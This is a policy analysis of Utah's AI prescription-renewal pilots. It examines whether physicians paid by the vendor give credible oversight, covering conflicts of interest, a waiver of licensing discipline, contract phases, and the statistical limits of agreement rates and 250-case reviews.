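# Vendor-employed physicians as oversight of clinical AI: conflicts of interest and independent review

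## What a vendor's physician is asked to check

A patient in Utah who takes amlodipine for high blood pressure can ask a computer program to renew the prescription. The program belongs to Doctronic, which runs an AI health assistant and a telehealth service. The patient proves their identity, photographs the pill bottle and answers questions about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illness. The program checks the prescription against Surescripts, a database of medication histories, applies clinical guidelines to the answers, and recommends another 90 days of the drug. A physician then reads the file and approves the renewal before the prescription goes to the pharmacy. If Doctronic pays the physician, the patient has had a medical check, but the company that sells the renewal supplied the person who did it.

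These steps follow the Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), a regulatory mitigation agreement. Under this kind of contract, the state suspends enforcement of named rules while a company tests an AI product. Companies that offer AI tools for diagnosis or for insurers' coverage decisions often promise that a physician checks the output. A vendor is the company that makes such a tool and offers it to patients. A vendor-employed physician is a licensed physician whom the vendor pays to do the checking, whether as an employee, as a contractor or through an affiliated medical practice. The value of that physician's approval depends a good deal on what the vendor has asked the physician to do.

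### Six roles

The word "physician" in a vendor's safety plan can stand for six kinds of work, and one person may do several of them.

A pre-issuance reviewer approves each AI decision before it takes effect. Doctronic committed to arranging this review for its first 250 patients. The reviewer checks whether the prescription renewal is clinically appropriate, whether the program took an accurate medication history and screened properly for drug interactions, and how well it assessed symptoms and reasoned from them.

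A retrospective reviewer checks the same things after the prescription has gone out. Under Doctronic's plan, reviewers do this for the next 1,000 patients, and then for 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month. A reviewer who finds a mistake can still call the patient, but the patient may already have been taking the tablets for some time.

An escalation physician takes over cases that the program, the patient or a pharmacist refers, and decides them instead of evaluating the program's decision. Under the Utah plan, the program must escalate a case if, for example, Surescripts has a record of a more recent prescription with a different dose. The weakness of this safeguard is that if the program is wrong and nothing in the case meets its thresholds for escalation, the physician will never see the case unless the patient or the pharmacist objects.

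The named prescriber, the clinician whose name appears on the prescription, may have checked nothing. Under Utah's agreement, the state's licensing division forgoes discipline against a clinician employed or contracted by Doctronic who relies on the program "solely by being the named prescriber" and has no direct dealings with the patient. Nolla Health, whose app prescribes acne creams in Utah, has a similar arrangement. Its chief executive said that each prescription will carry a clinician's name although no person writes it, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). A patient who sees the name on the label could easily assume that the clinician checked the prescription.

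A medical director or similar adviser sets the tool's rules, such as which drugs it may renew, which answers should trigger escalation, and how old a blood test may be. In its proposal to the state, Doctronic credits its "medical advisors" with choosing prescription renewals to start with. Such a physician may never read an individual file, but a badly chosen threshold affects every patient who meets it, not just the one whose file a careless reviewer gets wrong.

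Finally, a physician may act as judge in the company's own studies. Doctronic supported its application with a study comparing its program with board-certified clinicians on 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. The treatment plans aligned in 99.2 percent of cases. The company itself reviewed those cases, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, and both of its co-founders co-wrote the study. Where the diagnoses differed, an expert review rated the program's performance superior in 36.1 percent of cases. Such results depend on who decides whether two differently worded plans amount to the same treatment and which of two diagnoses is better.

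### Three jobs of oversight

Vendors and regulators tend to describe all of this as "oversight". The word covers three jobs:

1. stopping a wrong decision before it reaches a patient;
2. estimating how often the tool errs;
3. deciding whether the tool may run with less review.

To stop a bad renewal, a physician needs clinical competence, the relevant facts, enough time and the power to refuse, but does not need statistics. A reviewer who catches one dangerous drug interaction has protected that patient, even if the same reviewer might score the next hundred files unreliably.

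A physician estimating the AI tool's error rate can review its decisions weeks later and doesn't need the power to block them. But the physician must apply the same standard to every case, use cases that represent the tool's ordinary work, and be willing to record failures. The review usually produces an agreement rate, which is the share of AI decisions the physician judges appropriate.

The decision to reduce review is only partly medical, because someone must also decide how much error to accept in exchange for faster and cheaper prescriptions, and must have the authority to hold the company to that limit. In Utah, the state has that authority. Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety while physicians check every renewal before it is issued, and only then may physicians check renewals afterwards instead, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board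 Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). However, the state officials who make this decision rely on figures that the reviewing physicians produce.

A single approval can serve all three purposes. When the physician approves the amlodipine, the patient gets the drug, the agreement rate goes up, and the company moves a little closer to issuing prescriptions that nobody checks beforehand. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) sets out the conditions in Nolla's contract for advancing to a phase with less review. The program must agree with the reviewing physicians at least 95 percent of the time and miss no case that called for an immediate stop. In a set of 100 prescriptions, a sixth disagreement would hold the company back. A reviewer who hesitates over that sixth case is still answering a clinical question, but the answer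 now has a commercial consequence that the patient doesn't know about.

### Conflict of interest and independence

Dennis Thompson's *Understanding financial conflicts of interest* (1993), an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, gave the definition of a conflict of interest that later writers often quote. Spevick's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research* (2003) reproduces the wording, which defines a conflict as a set of conditions in which professional judgment about a primary interest, such as a patient's welfare, "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest", such as financial gain. The Institute of Medicine, part of the US National Academies, revised the definition in a 2009 report. The report's chapter on definitions, *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, describes a conflict as a set of circumstances that "creates a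 risk" of such undue influence on "professional judgment or actions".

Both changes matter for a vendor's reviewer. Referring to a risk removes any suggestion that such circumstances usually compromise judgement. Including actions covers a reviewer who recognises a mistake but fails to report it.

In the amlodipine case, the primary interest is the patient's health. The secondary interests are the physician's income and the revenue of the company that pays it. Wanting to earn a living is not improper, and the Institute of Medicine's committee accepted most secondary interests as legitimate within limits. They become objectionable when they outweigh the primary interest in a professional decision. The committee also explained that rules concentrate on money because it is easier to measure than ambition or friendship, though not necessarily more corrupting.

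A conflict of interest, on this account, is a fact about a person's situation. It exists whether or not the person gives way to it, so pointing it out does not accuse anyone of bias or bad faith. Physicians sometimes take offence anyway and say that others should judge them by their actual decisions. The committee replied that outsiders can rarely infer motives from a long series of small judgements, and that a serious attempt would be intrusive. It added that the people a decision affects often cannot tell whether it was sound, while experts who can tell may do so only after the damage. Many clinical decisions are also close calls. If a patient's last blood test is slightly out of date, honest physicians will differ over whether to renew the amlodipine or ask for a new test first. Hesitating between these options does not give a physician a conflict of interest, since the risk of renewing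 and the risk of leaving the patient without tablets both concern the patient's welfare.

The committee's point about impracticality may be weaker for AI tools than for ordinary practice. Doctronic has promised to log every decision point in its system, and an outside physician could reread the same files. The physician could then judge whether the approvals were sound, but not why the reviewer gave them.

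A conflict of interest puts a reviewer's independence in doubt. A reviewer is independent in fact if the secondary interest does not influence the judgement, and independent in appearance if an informed outsider would reasonably see the reviewer as independent. The Institute of Medicine's committee required both of anyone who reviews the decisions of a professional with a conflict: such reviewers "must be and must be viewed as being effective and independent". The committee disliked policies that set "perceived" conflicts apart from "actual" ones, because they imply that a conflict is unreal until someone has misbehaved, and they let uninformed suspicion count as evidence. This is why the definition of independence in appearance requires the outsider to be informed and the view to be reasonable.

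A vendor-employed physician may well be independent, but neither the patient nor the regulator can see that, and the physician's own assurance cannot prove it. The choice of reviewer can help the review appear independent. HealthDay reported that a physician chosen by the state's medical licensing board will oversee the prescription reviews at Nolla.

### The case for and against

Critics sometimes underrate the case for using the vendor's own physicians. These physicians know the tool. Doctronic has committed to training its physicians in the renewal program, and a physician who has read several hundred of its files will know where it tends to go wrong. They are also available immediately. Doctronic advertises licensed physicians around the clock in its *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program*, and pharmacists are to have a direct line to the company's physician group. An outside panel that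 met monthly could not act in time for a patient about to run out of medication.

Vendor-employed physicians can also lose their licences, and injured patients can sue them. Utah's agreement leaves patients' legal remedies intact, although it relaxes professional discipline for the named prescriber. The company has its own reasons to want careful reviewers, because Utah can cancel the pilot at any time and one serious injury could end it. Doctronic told the state that, under the usual arrangement, clinicians often renew prescriptions without any clinical interaction with the patient. That is a vendor's description of its competition, but if it is roughly right, a paid reviewer who reads a structured history gives a renewal more attention than many now receive. Most physicians who work for a hospital or clinic also have an employer with an interest in their decisions.

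However, the company chooses the reviewers, pays them and gains when they agree with its product. Most employed physicians assess patients, and their employer has no particular stake in each diagnosis, but a vendor's reviewer assesses the employer's own product. The vendor may also have customers other than patients. In *Doctronic's AI for prescription renewals gets OK from Utah, stirs some debate* (2026), Stanford physician N. Lance Downing told Managed Healthcare Executive that when a renewal platform also sells to payers, one should ask whether it is built mainly to serve patients or to control drug spending.

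In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot and warned against "AI or other financial motivations". The Utah Department of Commerce replied that neither the state nor the department had any interest in a company's financial outcomes. This is a fair answer to a charge against the officials, but it does not address the motives of the company or anyone it pays. The department also argued that the pilot was operating safely because a licensed physician reviewed every renewal, which makes that physician's credibility important.

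Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reported that, as of March 2026, there were no plans for an independent evaluation of the program's performance after launch or for publication of Doctronic's own findings. The state has since published five months of results, but they largely show how often the reviewing physicians agreed with the program. Those physicians worked from information the AI had gathered, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. If the program never learned that a patient has been fainting, a physician who reads only its file won't learn it either, whether or not the vendor employs that physician.

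### Credible for which job?

These two positions disagree less than they seem to, because they concern different jobs. The Institute of Medicine's committee judged the severity of a conflict of interest by how likely undue influence is and how much harm it could cause. The likelihood depends on the size of the financial interest, the length and closeness of the relationship, and the physician's discretion. The potential harm depends on what is at stake, how many people a decision affects, and how accountable the physician is for it.

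One job of a vendor's physician is to stop bad renewals. Doctronic charged $4 for each renewal in January 2026, according to Becker's Hospital Review, so one refusal costs it very little, while a preventable stroke could end the pilot. The patient, the physician and the company want much the same thing, and the physician's licence is at risk if the result is bad. Haste, missing information and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, are likelier threats than a conflict of interest, and an outside reviewer would face them too. A vendor's physician can therefore be quite credible as a last check on a single prescription, at least while refusals are uncommon enough that the company doesn't start tracking them.

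The physician has more discretion when estimating the error rate. If a file lacks a recent blood test, the reviewer may record an error by the program or just note a personal preference for more information. A reviewer who resolves such doubts in the employer's favour can raise the agreement rate by several points without making any entry that looks wrong. No patient will complain about a generous score, and few people are in a position to notice one. The risk of losing a licence or being sued, which is a strong check on a physician who releases a drug, has little effect here.

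The vendor has most to gain from the decision to reduce review, since a service that needs a physician for every $4 renewal saves little physician time. That decision also affects every later patient. A vendor's physicians can contribute evidence to it, but they are poorly placed to make it, and their agreement should arguably not be enough to trigger it. A reviewer's own interest may also conflict with the vendor's. A contractor paid per file loses work once the program qualifies for lighter checking, whereas a salaried physician with shares in the company stands to profit. Judging a reviewer's conflict of interest therefore requires knowing how the vendor pays the reviewer and who can dismiss the reviewer for disagreeing.

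## Utah's AI prescribing pilots: who reviews, and under what terms

Doctronic's contract with Utah requires reviewers to have a medical licence, and several passages imply that they work for the company, but it does not mention salaries, fees per file or shares. The contract was still headed "draft" when the three parties signed it on 23 and 24 October 2025. They were Doctronic, the Division of Professional Licensing, which can discipline Utah's physicians, and the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which runs the state's AI pilots. Prescription renewals began that December, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

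### One renewal, from login to pharmacy

The Utah Department of Commerce published the contract with Doctronic's proposal attached, which describes how a patient's request is handled. Doctronic pays an outside identity service, probably CLEAR or ID.me, to confirm who the patient is, and software checks that identity against the name in the photograph of the pill bottle. If the two don't match, the patient gets an email address for technical support, and no physician is told about the request.

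A clinician may first become involved at the Surescripts check, but only if the database holds a newer prescription at a different dose. After that, a physician steps in if the patient gives a complicated or contradictory answer to the program's questions, or asks for a human, which the patient can do at any point.

When nothing of this kind comes up, the first physician to see the file is the one reviewing the program's recommendation. The pharmacist can see that an AI system generated the prescription. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a pharmacist with doubts can call a Doctronic physician or ask the company for the original prescriber's name. The pharmacist is the only professional on this route who works outside Doctronic, and under the contract the pharmacist's doubts go to a person who works for the company. The physician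 who first prescribed the amlodipine has no part in the process.

Every physician in the sequence therefore appears to be Doctronic's. The proposal refers to a "Doctronic Physicians Group", and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* attributes the pilot's published results to Doctronic physicians. The contract neither requires the company to use its own physicians for the review nor prevents it from doing so. Doctronic also has a telehealth business with more than 100 physicians in Utah, who see patients by video for $39 a visit. If the renewal reviewers come from that network, they may depend on the company for much more than their reviewing work, and a physician who challenged renewals might worry about losing video patients too.

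The reviewer also has limited information about the patient. In May 2026 the state considered whether to require, as a condition of the pilot, access to the health record kept by the patient's regular in-person provider. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) weighed the advantages of such access against the information that American clinicians usually have when they renew a prescription. The state's October list of Doctronic's main commitments does not include access to this record.

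### How many renewals a physician checks

Some published accounts differ from the signed terms, which call for review of the first 250 patients before prescriptions are issued, the next 1,000 afterwards, and then 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month. Becker's reported in January 2026 that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each medication class, after which the program would renew drugs in that class on its own. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, from the law firm Dinsmore, gave the same 250 per class, followed by random checks on about 10 percent. Fierce Healthcare put the 10 percent sampling in phase two.

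The signed contract and any written amendments govern, because the contract can be changed only in writing. The claim of a 250-prescription threshold per class was therefore wrong in January, but it became roughly right when the parties amended the contract in 2026. Each group of medications now qualifies for phase two separately, once Doctronic has filled 250 prescriptions in that group. The other claims still do not match the contract, because no group goes straight from full review to none, and sampling happens in phase three. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy mentions no change to either point in its account of the amendment.

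The amendment could require physicians to review many more files. Doctronic's drug list has at least nine classes, from cardiovascular drugs to glaucoma drops. If the amendment's groups follow those classes, physicians will have to read at least 2,250 files before the last group moves on. The amendment also prevents the program from qualifying to renew a type of drug that no reviewer has seen it handle. Under the original rule, it could have qualified to renew antidepressants after reviews of 250 patients who mostly took blood-pressure tablets.

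But it does not guarantee 250 different people in each group. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder and co-chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare that many patients return almost immediately for a second or third prescription. Someone who takes amlodipine, losartan and atorvastatin could count three times towards the cardiovascular group, with much the same medical history each time.

The amendment also took two drugs off the list: butalbital, a sedative found in some headache tablets, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

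The signed contract sets no pass mark for phase one. Doctronic's proposal gives no target figures for its phase-one benchmarks, which include the agreement rate, the share of eligible requests that the program approves, and the share of prescriptions that reach the pharmacy without a technical fault. If a company met the patient count with an agreement rate of 99 percent or 80 percent, an outsider reading the contract could not tell whether it had earned the next phase.

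The state fills this gap with its own discretion. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy must approve the move to phase two, according to *Authorized AI Pilots*, its public register of these contracts. Discretion has an advantage over a fixed threshold, because an official can examine what produced a high agreement rate and still refuse approval, whereas a threshold gives the company and its reviewers a number to aim for. But an official who relies on judgement needs evidence that the company did not produce.

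### The discipline waiver

Each company in the refill pilots employs a licensed physician whose name goes on the renewals, because a computer program has no licence to prescribe. In the later phases, that physician will often not have read the patient's file.

A physician who lends their name to prescriptions they never considered could ordinarily face action from licensing authorities. Schedule A of Doctronic's contract lists the rules that Utah will not enforce. Under section 15(D), the Division of Professional Licensing will not enforce specified state provisions on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a provider employed or contracted by Doctronic who only lends a name and deals directly with neither the patient nor another health care provider.

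The waiver binds only that division, so an injured patient can still sue, other state bodies can still act against the company, and federal law still applies. It covers only renewals of drugs on the agreed list, so it does not protect a physician who makes a mistake in one of Doctronic's video visits. It lasts only as long as the contract. According to Holland & Knight, Utah's newer contracts do not lower the professional standard of care for the clinicians involved. Doctronic carries malpractice insurance that covers the AI system.

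Read literally, however, section 15(D) gives the most protection to the physician who does the least. It probably does not excuse a careless pre-issuance review, because a physician who reads the amlodipine file and approves it does more than lend a name. It also seems not to cover a named prescriber who telephones the patient to settle a doubt, because that is direct interaction. The drafters may only have wanted to let somebody sign on the program's behalf, and the division might never pursue a physician for making a helpful call. Even so, a cautious lawyer would be unlikely to advise the named prescriber to make one.

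The AI policy office assures patients that the licensing standards for professionals in its pilots are "untouched". The standards do remain law, but the agency responsible for them has promised not to enforce them against a certain class of Doctronic's clinicians. Most patients would not realize this from the office's assurance.

This weakens one of the better arguments for trusting a vendor's physicians, which is that they can lose their licences. The argument holds for a physician who reviews a renewal before it is issued. For the named prescriber in a later phase, accountability depends mostly on civil liability, which requires a patient to be harmed, trace the harm to the renewal and decide to sue.

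### What Doctronic reports and what it stands to gain

Utah gets most of its information about the pilot from Doctronic. Each month the company must report how many renewals the program accepted and refused, how many of each a physician reviewed, and how often the physician and the program agreed. It also sends complaints, redacted excerpts from a random sample of cases, and any "trends or observations" from its "in-house licensed physicians". It must report harm to patients only if it "becomes aware" of it, and a patient who faints at home and goes to an emergency department may not think to tell Doctronic.

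About three months into the pilot, the state had received two of these monthly reports, and neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic itself had used a published medical risk scale to rate the cases in which its physicians disagreed with the program, and had rated none above "minor-to-moderate". Outside testers found weaknesses in the system, but the office concluded that the pilot's safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users.

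State law requires the office to audit each pilot while its contract is in force, and the office says it verifies the key figures. Such an audit can show that a company has miscounted its disagreements, but someone with clinical training would have to reread the files to find out whether the physicians scored too generously.

Doctronic's plans give it a growing stake in those scores. The company has said that its $4 fee is temporary and may fall as the service grows, and that insurance or annual memberships may fund the service instead. A lower fee would cover even less of a physician's time.

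Doctronic also wants to renew more drugs in more places. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that the company hopes to add injectable medicines, including GLP-1 drugs for diabetes, once the system has proved safe. He and his co-founder Adam Oskowitz have talked to officials in Texas, Arizona and Missouri, Becker's Hospital Review reported, and would like a national route to approval so that they don't have to negotiate with each state. The obvious evidence for any regulator they approach is the Utah results, which Doctronic's physicians produce.

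Oskowitz, the co-chief executive, is also a physician, and he has called the program "infinitely safer than a human doctor". A reviewer who keeps finding mistakes is therefore contradicting a public claim by a senior colleague with medical authority. Oskowitz may sincerely believe the claim, and a physician running the company may well take clinical risk more seriously than a manager without medical training would.

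The reviewers' verdicts also shape the product. When they judged some of the program's refusals overly cautious, Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That may be good for patients, since a patient wrongly refused a renewal can run out of tablets. But reviewers also help the company sell more renewals when they call refusals excessive, and reduce its sales when they call approvals unsafe.

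### The Medical Licensing Board's objection

Utah's Medical Licensing Board, which advises the state on the regulation of physicians, complained in a letter of 20 April that it learned of the pilot only after the program had gone live (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). Yet Doctronic's proposal had promised to share its performance benchmarking results with the state medical board. Eight physicians and three physician assistants signed the letter.

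The signatories argued that even a routine renewal is a clinical decision, because someone has to consider whether the dose is still right, whether side effects or interactions have appeared, and whether the drug still works. Patients who keep refilling without this assessment can stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. The signatories wanted the pilot suspended pending further discussion, and alleged that financial motives had already overridden the duty to protect patients. The American College of Physicians also wrote to the board's chair, objecting to renewals without a physician's review at the time of renewal.

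The state refused the next day, citing the physicians' review of every renewal. The directors of the licensing division and the AI policy office explained why in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). They wrote that several medical professionals had examined the pilot before launch and that the state had adopted many of their suggestions. They reminded the board that its role was advisory and suggested in a footnote that members had sidestepped the state's open-meetings law by acting outside a public meeting. They also invited the board to examine the pilot's data with them and to comment on future proposals.

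The appeal to physician review was a reasonable answer to the demand for immediate suspension. If a competent physician reads every file and can refuse, the program can do little harm unless the physician also misses the error. But the board was mostly worried about a system that would renew prescriptions without a physician, and the safety of phase one is little evidence that such a system would be safe. Neither letter mentions that the reviewing physicians work for Doctronic. The state treated "a licensed human physician" as a sufficient description of the safeguard, and the board did not challenge this, even though it raised concerns about financial motives.

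The directors also wrote that the state does not "promote any private company". However, the state had already made itself appear close to the company in its news release on the pilot, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*. That appearance matters more because, in practice, no federal regulator is overseeing the pilot alongside Utah. The Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

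Relations between the AI policy office and the board later improved, and by the time the pilot was about seven months old, they had a joint working group. Zach Boyd, the office's director, told Fierce Healthcare that he did not want any sense of "infighting". The group now discusses proposals before the state approves them, and the office has said that outside evaluators will vet new proposals on clinical and technical grounds. These steps address the board's complaint that nobody had consulted it, but they apply before a pilot starts and do not put an outsider in charge of judging the renewals once it is running.

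More important for that purpose, Fierce Healthcare reported that the office had begun an independent review of the pilot, though it had no plan for one in March. The review could give the office the evidence it needs to decide on phase two, provided the reviewers reread enough files and do not answer to Doctronic.

### The October 2026 pilots

On 5 October 2026 Utah announced three more clinical pilots, two of which involve prescriptions. Nolla Health's program uses photographs of the patient's face to choose creams and gels for mild to moderate acne. August AI, a health companion app, will refill maintenance drugs much as Doctronic does. The terms differ from those of the first contract in ways that suggest the state has learned from it.

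| | Doctronic, as amended | Nolla Health | August AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before issue | A physician reviews every renewal; each medication group needs 250 prescriptions before it can advance | Two physicians review every prescription in the first stage | A licensed provider reviews the first 250 refills |
| After issue | Physicians review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients | Physicians review every prescription in the second stage | Providers review each of the next 1,000 refills |
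| Later sampling | 5 to 10 percent a month | At least 10 percent | At least 5 percent in every medication class |
| Status in mid-October 2026 | Still in phase one | Active since 5 October | Not yet started |

Nolla's contract, which the state signed on 22 September, is stricter than Doctronic's in most respects. It sets a pass mark, the 95 percent threshold, which Doctronic's does not. Nolla must report harm within 24 hours and may not use its terms of service to limit its liability. The stricter terms make sense because Nolla's program starts treatments as well as renewing them. A patient renewing amlodipine has already seen a prescriber, whereas a Nolla patient may not have. However, a mistake with an acne cream will usually do less harm than one with a heart drug.

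Two reviewers should catch more mistakes than one, but the second adds little independence if Nolla pays both, since both have the same reason to please the company. How Nolla counts split decisions could also determine whether its program meets the 95 percent threshold. In Doctronic's published results, physicians agreed with 91 percent of its program's recommendations at first reading, but with 97 percent when a second physician's approval could settle a disagreement.

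The board-chosen physician reported by HealthDay is the most promising safeguard but also the least clearly described. The state's summary of the contract, in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy register, mentions only two Utah-licensed physicians, and Holland & Knight described the same two without mentioning a role for the board. The board-chosen physician might be one of these two or might supervise both. Neither account identifies who pays that physician.

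The arrangement would still have some value if Nolla paid the physician, because a company that cannot choose its reviewer cannot seek out a lenient one. The greater danger would arise if Nolla could dismiss the physician, or send the work elsewhere, after too many disagreements. Who pays matters much less if the board decides both who is appointed and when the appointment ends.

Nolla's other physicians are in a position similar to Doctronic's. The division has agreed not to take action against those who rely on the program for acne prescriptions within the contract's terms. Nolla earns its income differently, though. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that its subscriptions start at $4.99 a month. If a reviewer refuses a prescription, Doctronic loses a $4 fee, while Nolla could lose a customer who pays about $60 a year.

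August AI's contract keeps Doctronic's original numbers but counts refills instead of patients, and each new phase needs the state's written approval. August's reviewers must be licensed providers but need not be physicians. The rule for later sampling is better than Doctronic's because August must sample every class of drugs, and a 5 percent sample of all refills could easily miss a rarely used class. At least initially, patients can have no more than three AI refills of a drug in a row before a human provider has to see them, a check that does not depend on how anyone scores the program.

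The state has been more explicit about independence with a public institution than with these companies. In September 2026 it signed a framework agreement with University of Utah Health that lets the university propose pilots. Because the university is part of the state government, the agreement bars it from taking part in the state's audit of those pilots. The rule covers the state's audit and not the daily clinical review, but the principle that whoever runs a product should not also audit how it is reviewed applies equally to vendors.

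### Where Doctronic's pilot stands

A year after the signing, Doctronic was still in phase one. According to the state's register in mid-October 2026, a licensed practitioner still authorised every request and the office had not approved phase two. The register gave the contract's end date as 24 October and listed no extension. In its public answers on that day, the office still said that renewal was not automatic and that it would decide on any continuation. The office does not seem to have published any findings from the independent review by then.

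Doctronic's contract permits one extension of up to 12 months, which the company had to request at least 30 days before the end of the term. The office now tells applicants that it may grant two extensions, citing a section of the state code that the Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026) renumbered effective 6 May. Lawyers would have to determine whether a company that signed under the older wording could claim the second extension, but the question would not arise until late 2027.

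Without an extension, the state's relief and the protection for named prescribers both end. Doctronic's physicians could still renew amlodipine in the ordinary way, because the contract never covered the rest of the company's telehealth business. The company would also have to give the state a written report on the pilot within 30 days, including any harm to patients and any lawsuits. The office must report to the Legislature on all its pilots before 30 November each year.

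Extending the pilot in phase one would be the cautious choice and would give the independent review time to report before any physician stops reading files in advance. Doctronic would have to keep paying physicians to check $4 renewals during the extension.

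## What agreement rates can and cannot show

Utah will probably use agreement and escalation rates to decide when physicians can stop reading every file. In April 2026 the Utah Department of Commerce invited the medical licensing board to evaluate the program by its "AI-to-physician concordance rates and escalation metrics", and in May the state published these figures for the pilot's first five months. The program recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the first physician to read the file agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. It escalated the other 28 percent. Physicians considered 69 percent of these escalations appropriate and 31 percent overcautious.

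Fierce Healthcare described the sample as small, but neither it nor TechTarget reported the number of cases, which is needed to calculate the margin of error. If the program made 250 recommendations, for example, an observed rate of 91 percent would be compatible with a true rate of about 87 to 94 percent.

Agreement is also different from accuracy. The physicians worked from the AI's own files, so the 91 percent agreement rate is a much better test of the program's reasoning than of the questions it asked. The other 9 percent of cases were not necessarily the program's mistakes. TechTarget reported that the physician in those cases wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, but the physician could have been wrong to think it was needed.

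### How 91 percent became 97 percent

The pilot's higher published figure, 97 percent, counts a renewal as appropriate if either of two physicians approved it. Out of 100 recommendations, the first physician approved 91 and questioned 9. The second physician read those 9 and approved about 6, leaving about 3 that neither physician would approve.

A second opinion on a disputed case is sensible medicine, and the second physician may well have been right about all six. But rereading only the disputed files can only raise the agreement rate or leave it unchanged. To lower it, someone would have to reread the 91 files on which the first physician and the program agreed. The Utah Department of Commerce told the licensing board that disagreements receive further review and a risk score, and did not mention rereading agreements. If nobody reread them, any errors that both the program and the first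 physician missed remain in those 91 files.

Suppose a second physician had reread the 91 that the first approved and asked for more information in 5 of them. The published figure would still be 97 percent, because one approval is enough. If both physicians had to approve, the figure would be 86 percent, and it could be at most 91 percent even if the second physician objected to none of the 91.

The risk scores have the same gap. Doctronic rated the disagreements between its AI and the physician as minor-to-moderate risks at worst, but it would not have rated a dangerous renewal that both approved.

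One-sided rereading also affects the claim that the program is overcautious. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, an undated set of slides for the licensing board, describes the program as "generally showing overcaution, which is good". At first reading, physicians found it too cautious in about 9 of every 100 cases and wanted more information before a renewal in about 6, which is only a slight lean towards caution. The second reading reduced the 6 to about 2, which makes the program look much more cautious. Press accounts mention no second reading of the cases that the first physician called overcautious, some of which might have been properly cautious.

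The same slides report that clinicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. The published figures are not enough to establish this. Two physicians agreed in only about 3 of the 9 disputed cases, which were presumably harder than average, and nobody appears to have measured their agreement on the other 91. If second readers had accepted all 91, physicians would agree with each other in about 94 of 100 cases and with the program in 91. If second readers had objected to about 3 of the 91, the two rates would be equal and the claim would be right. The state may have unpublished data on this.

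Doctronic has one check that covers cases where the physician agrees with the AI. In its proposal to the Utah Department of Commerce, the company promises to have a language model review every patient interaction. This could catch a physician's careless approval, but Doctronic runs the review, and a second model may well miss what the first one missed.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two reviewers who both approve most renewals will often agree even if neither reads the files. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement rate with the rate expected if each reviewer approved the same share of renewals but chose them at random.

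For Doctronic this requires an assumption, namely that a physician who called an escalation appropriate would not have renewed the drug on the information in the file. The physician might still have renewed it after phoning the patient. On that assumption, 1,000 cases at the published rates would divide like this:

| | Physician would renew | Physician would not renew yet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
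| Program recommended renewal | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| Program escalated | 87 | 193 | 280 |
| Total | 742 | 258 | 1,000 |

The program and the first physician agreed in 655 + 193 = 848 cases, so the observed agreement is about 0.85. The program approved 72 percent of cases and the physicians 74.2 percent. By chance, both would approve in 0.72 × 0.742, or about 53 percent of cases, and both would hold back in 0.28 × 0.258, or about 7 percent. The expected agreement is therefore about 0.61. Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond chance, divided by the most that anyone could achieve:

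κ = (0.848 − 0.606) / (1 − 0.606) ≈ 0.61

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The program's kappa was about 0.61, which is respectable for judgements on which physicians themselves differ, but much less striking than 91 or 97 percent. A program that recommended renewal for everyone would have agreed with these physicians 74 percent of the time and scored a kappa of 0.

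Kappa gives every disagreement the same weight, although an unnecessary referral takes some of the patient's time and an unsafe renewal could do much more harm. The right-hand column of the table is more useful for judging safety. The first physician would have held back 258 renewals, and the program recommended 65 of them, or about a quarter. Counting the second physician's approvals, with the program's recommendations unchanged, reduces this to 22 of 215, or about a tenth, and raises kappa to 0.71.

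Kappa also cannot correct for the program's influence on the physicians. They were reviewing recommendations the program had already made, so some of their agreement may come from automation bias. If a physician approves a renewal because the program did, kappa counts it the same as an independent approval.

### How much 250 cases can rule out

Suppose physicians had checked Doctronic's first 250 renewals and found no serious error, such as a renewal that puts a patient in hospital. If the program makes serious errors in a proportion *p* of renewals, the chance that 250 renewals contain none is (1 − *p*)^250. This falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 1.2 percent. Finding no serious errors in 250 renewals therefore rules out, with 95 percent confidence, only serious error rates above about 1.2 percent. A shortcut for calculating this limit is to divide 3 by the number of renewals checked.

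An error rate of 1.2 percent would mean 120 serious errors in 10,000 renewals. Nobody has shown that the error rate of Doctronic's program is close to that high, but finding no serious errors in 250 files would not rule it out. Scale matters because Oskowitz hopes AI will let doctors manage thousands more patients than they do now, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

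The 1.2 percent also assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice only half, the limit doubles to 2.4 percent.

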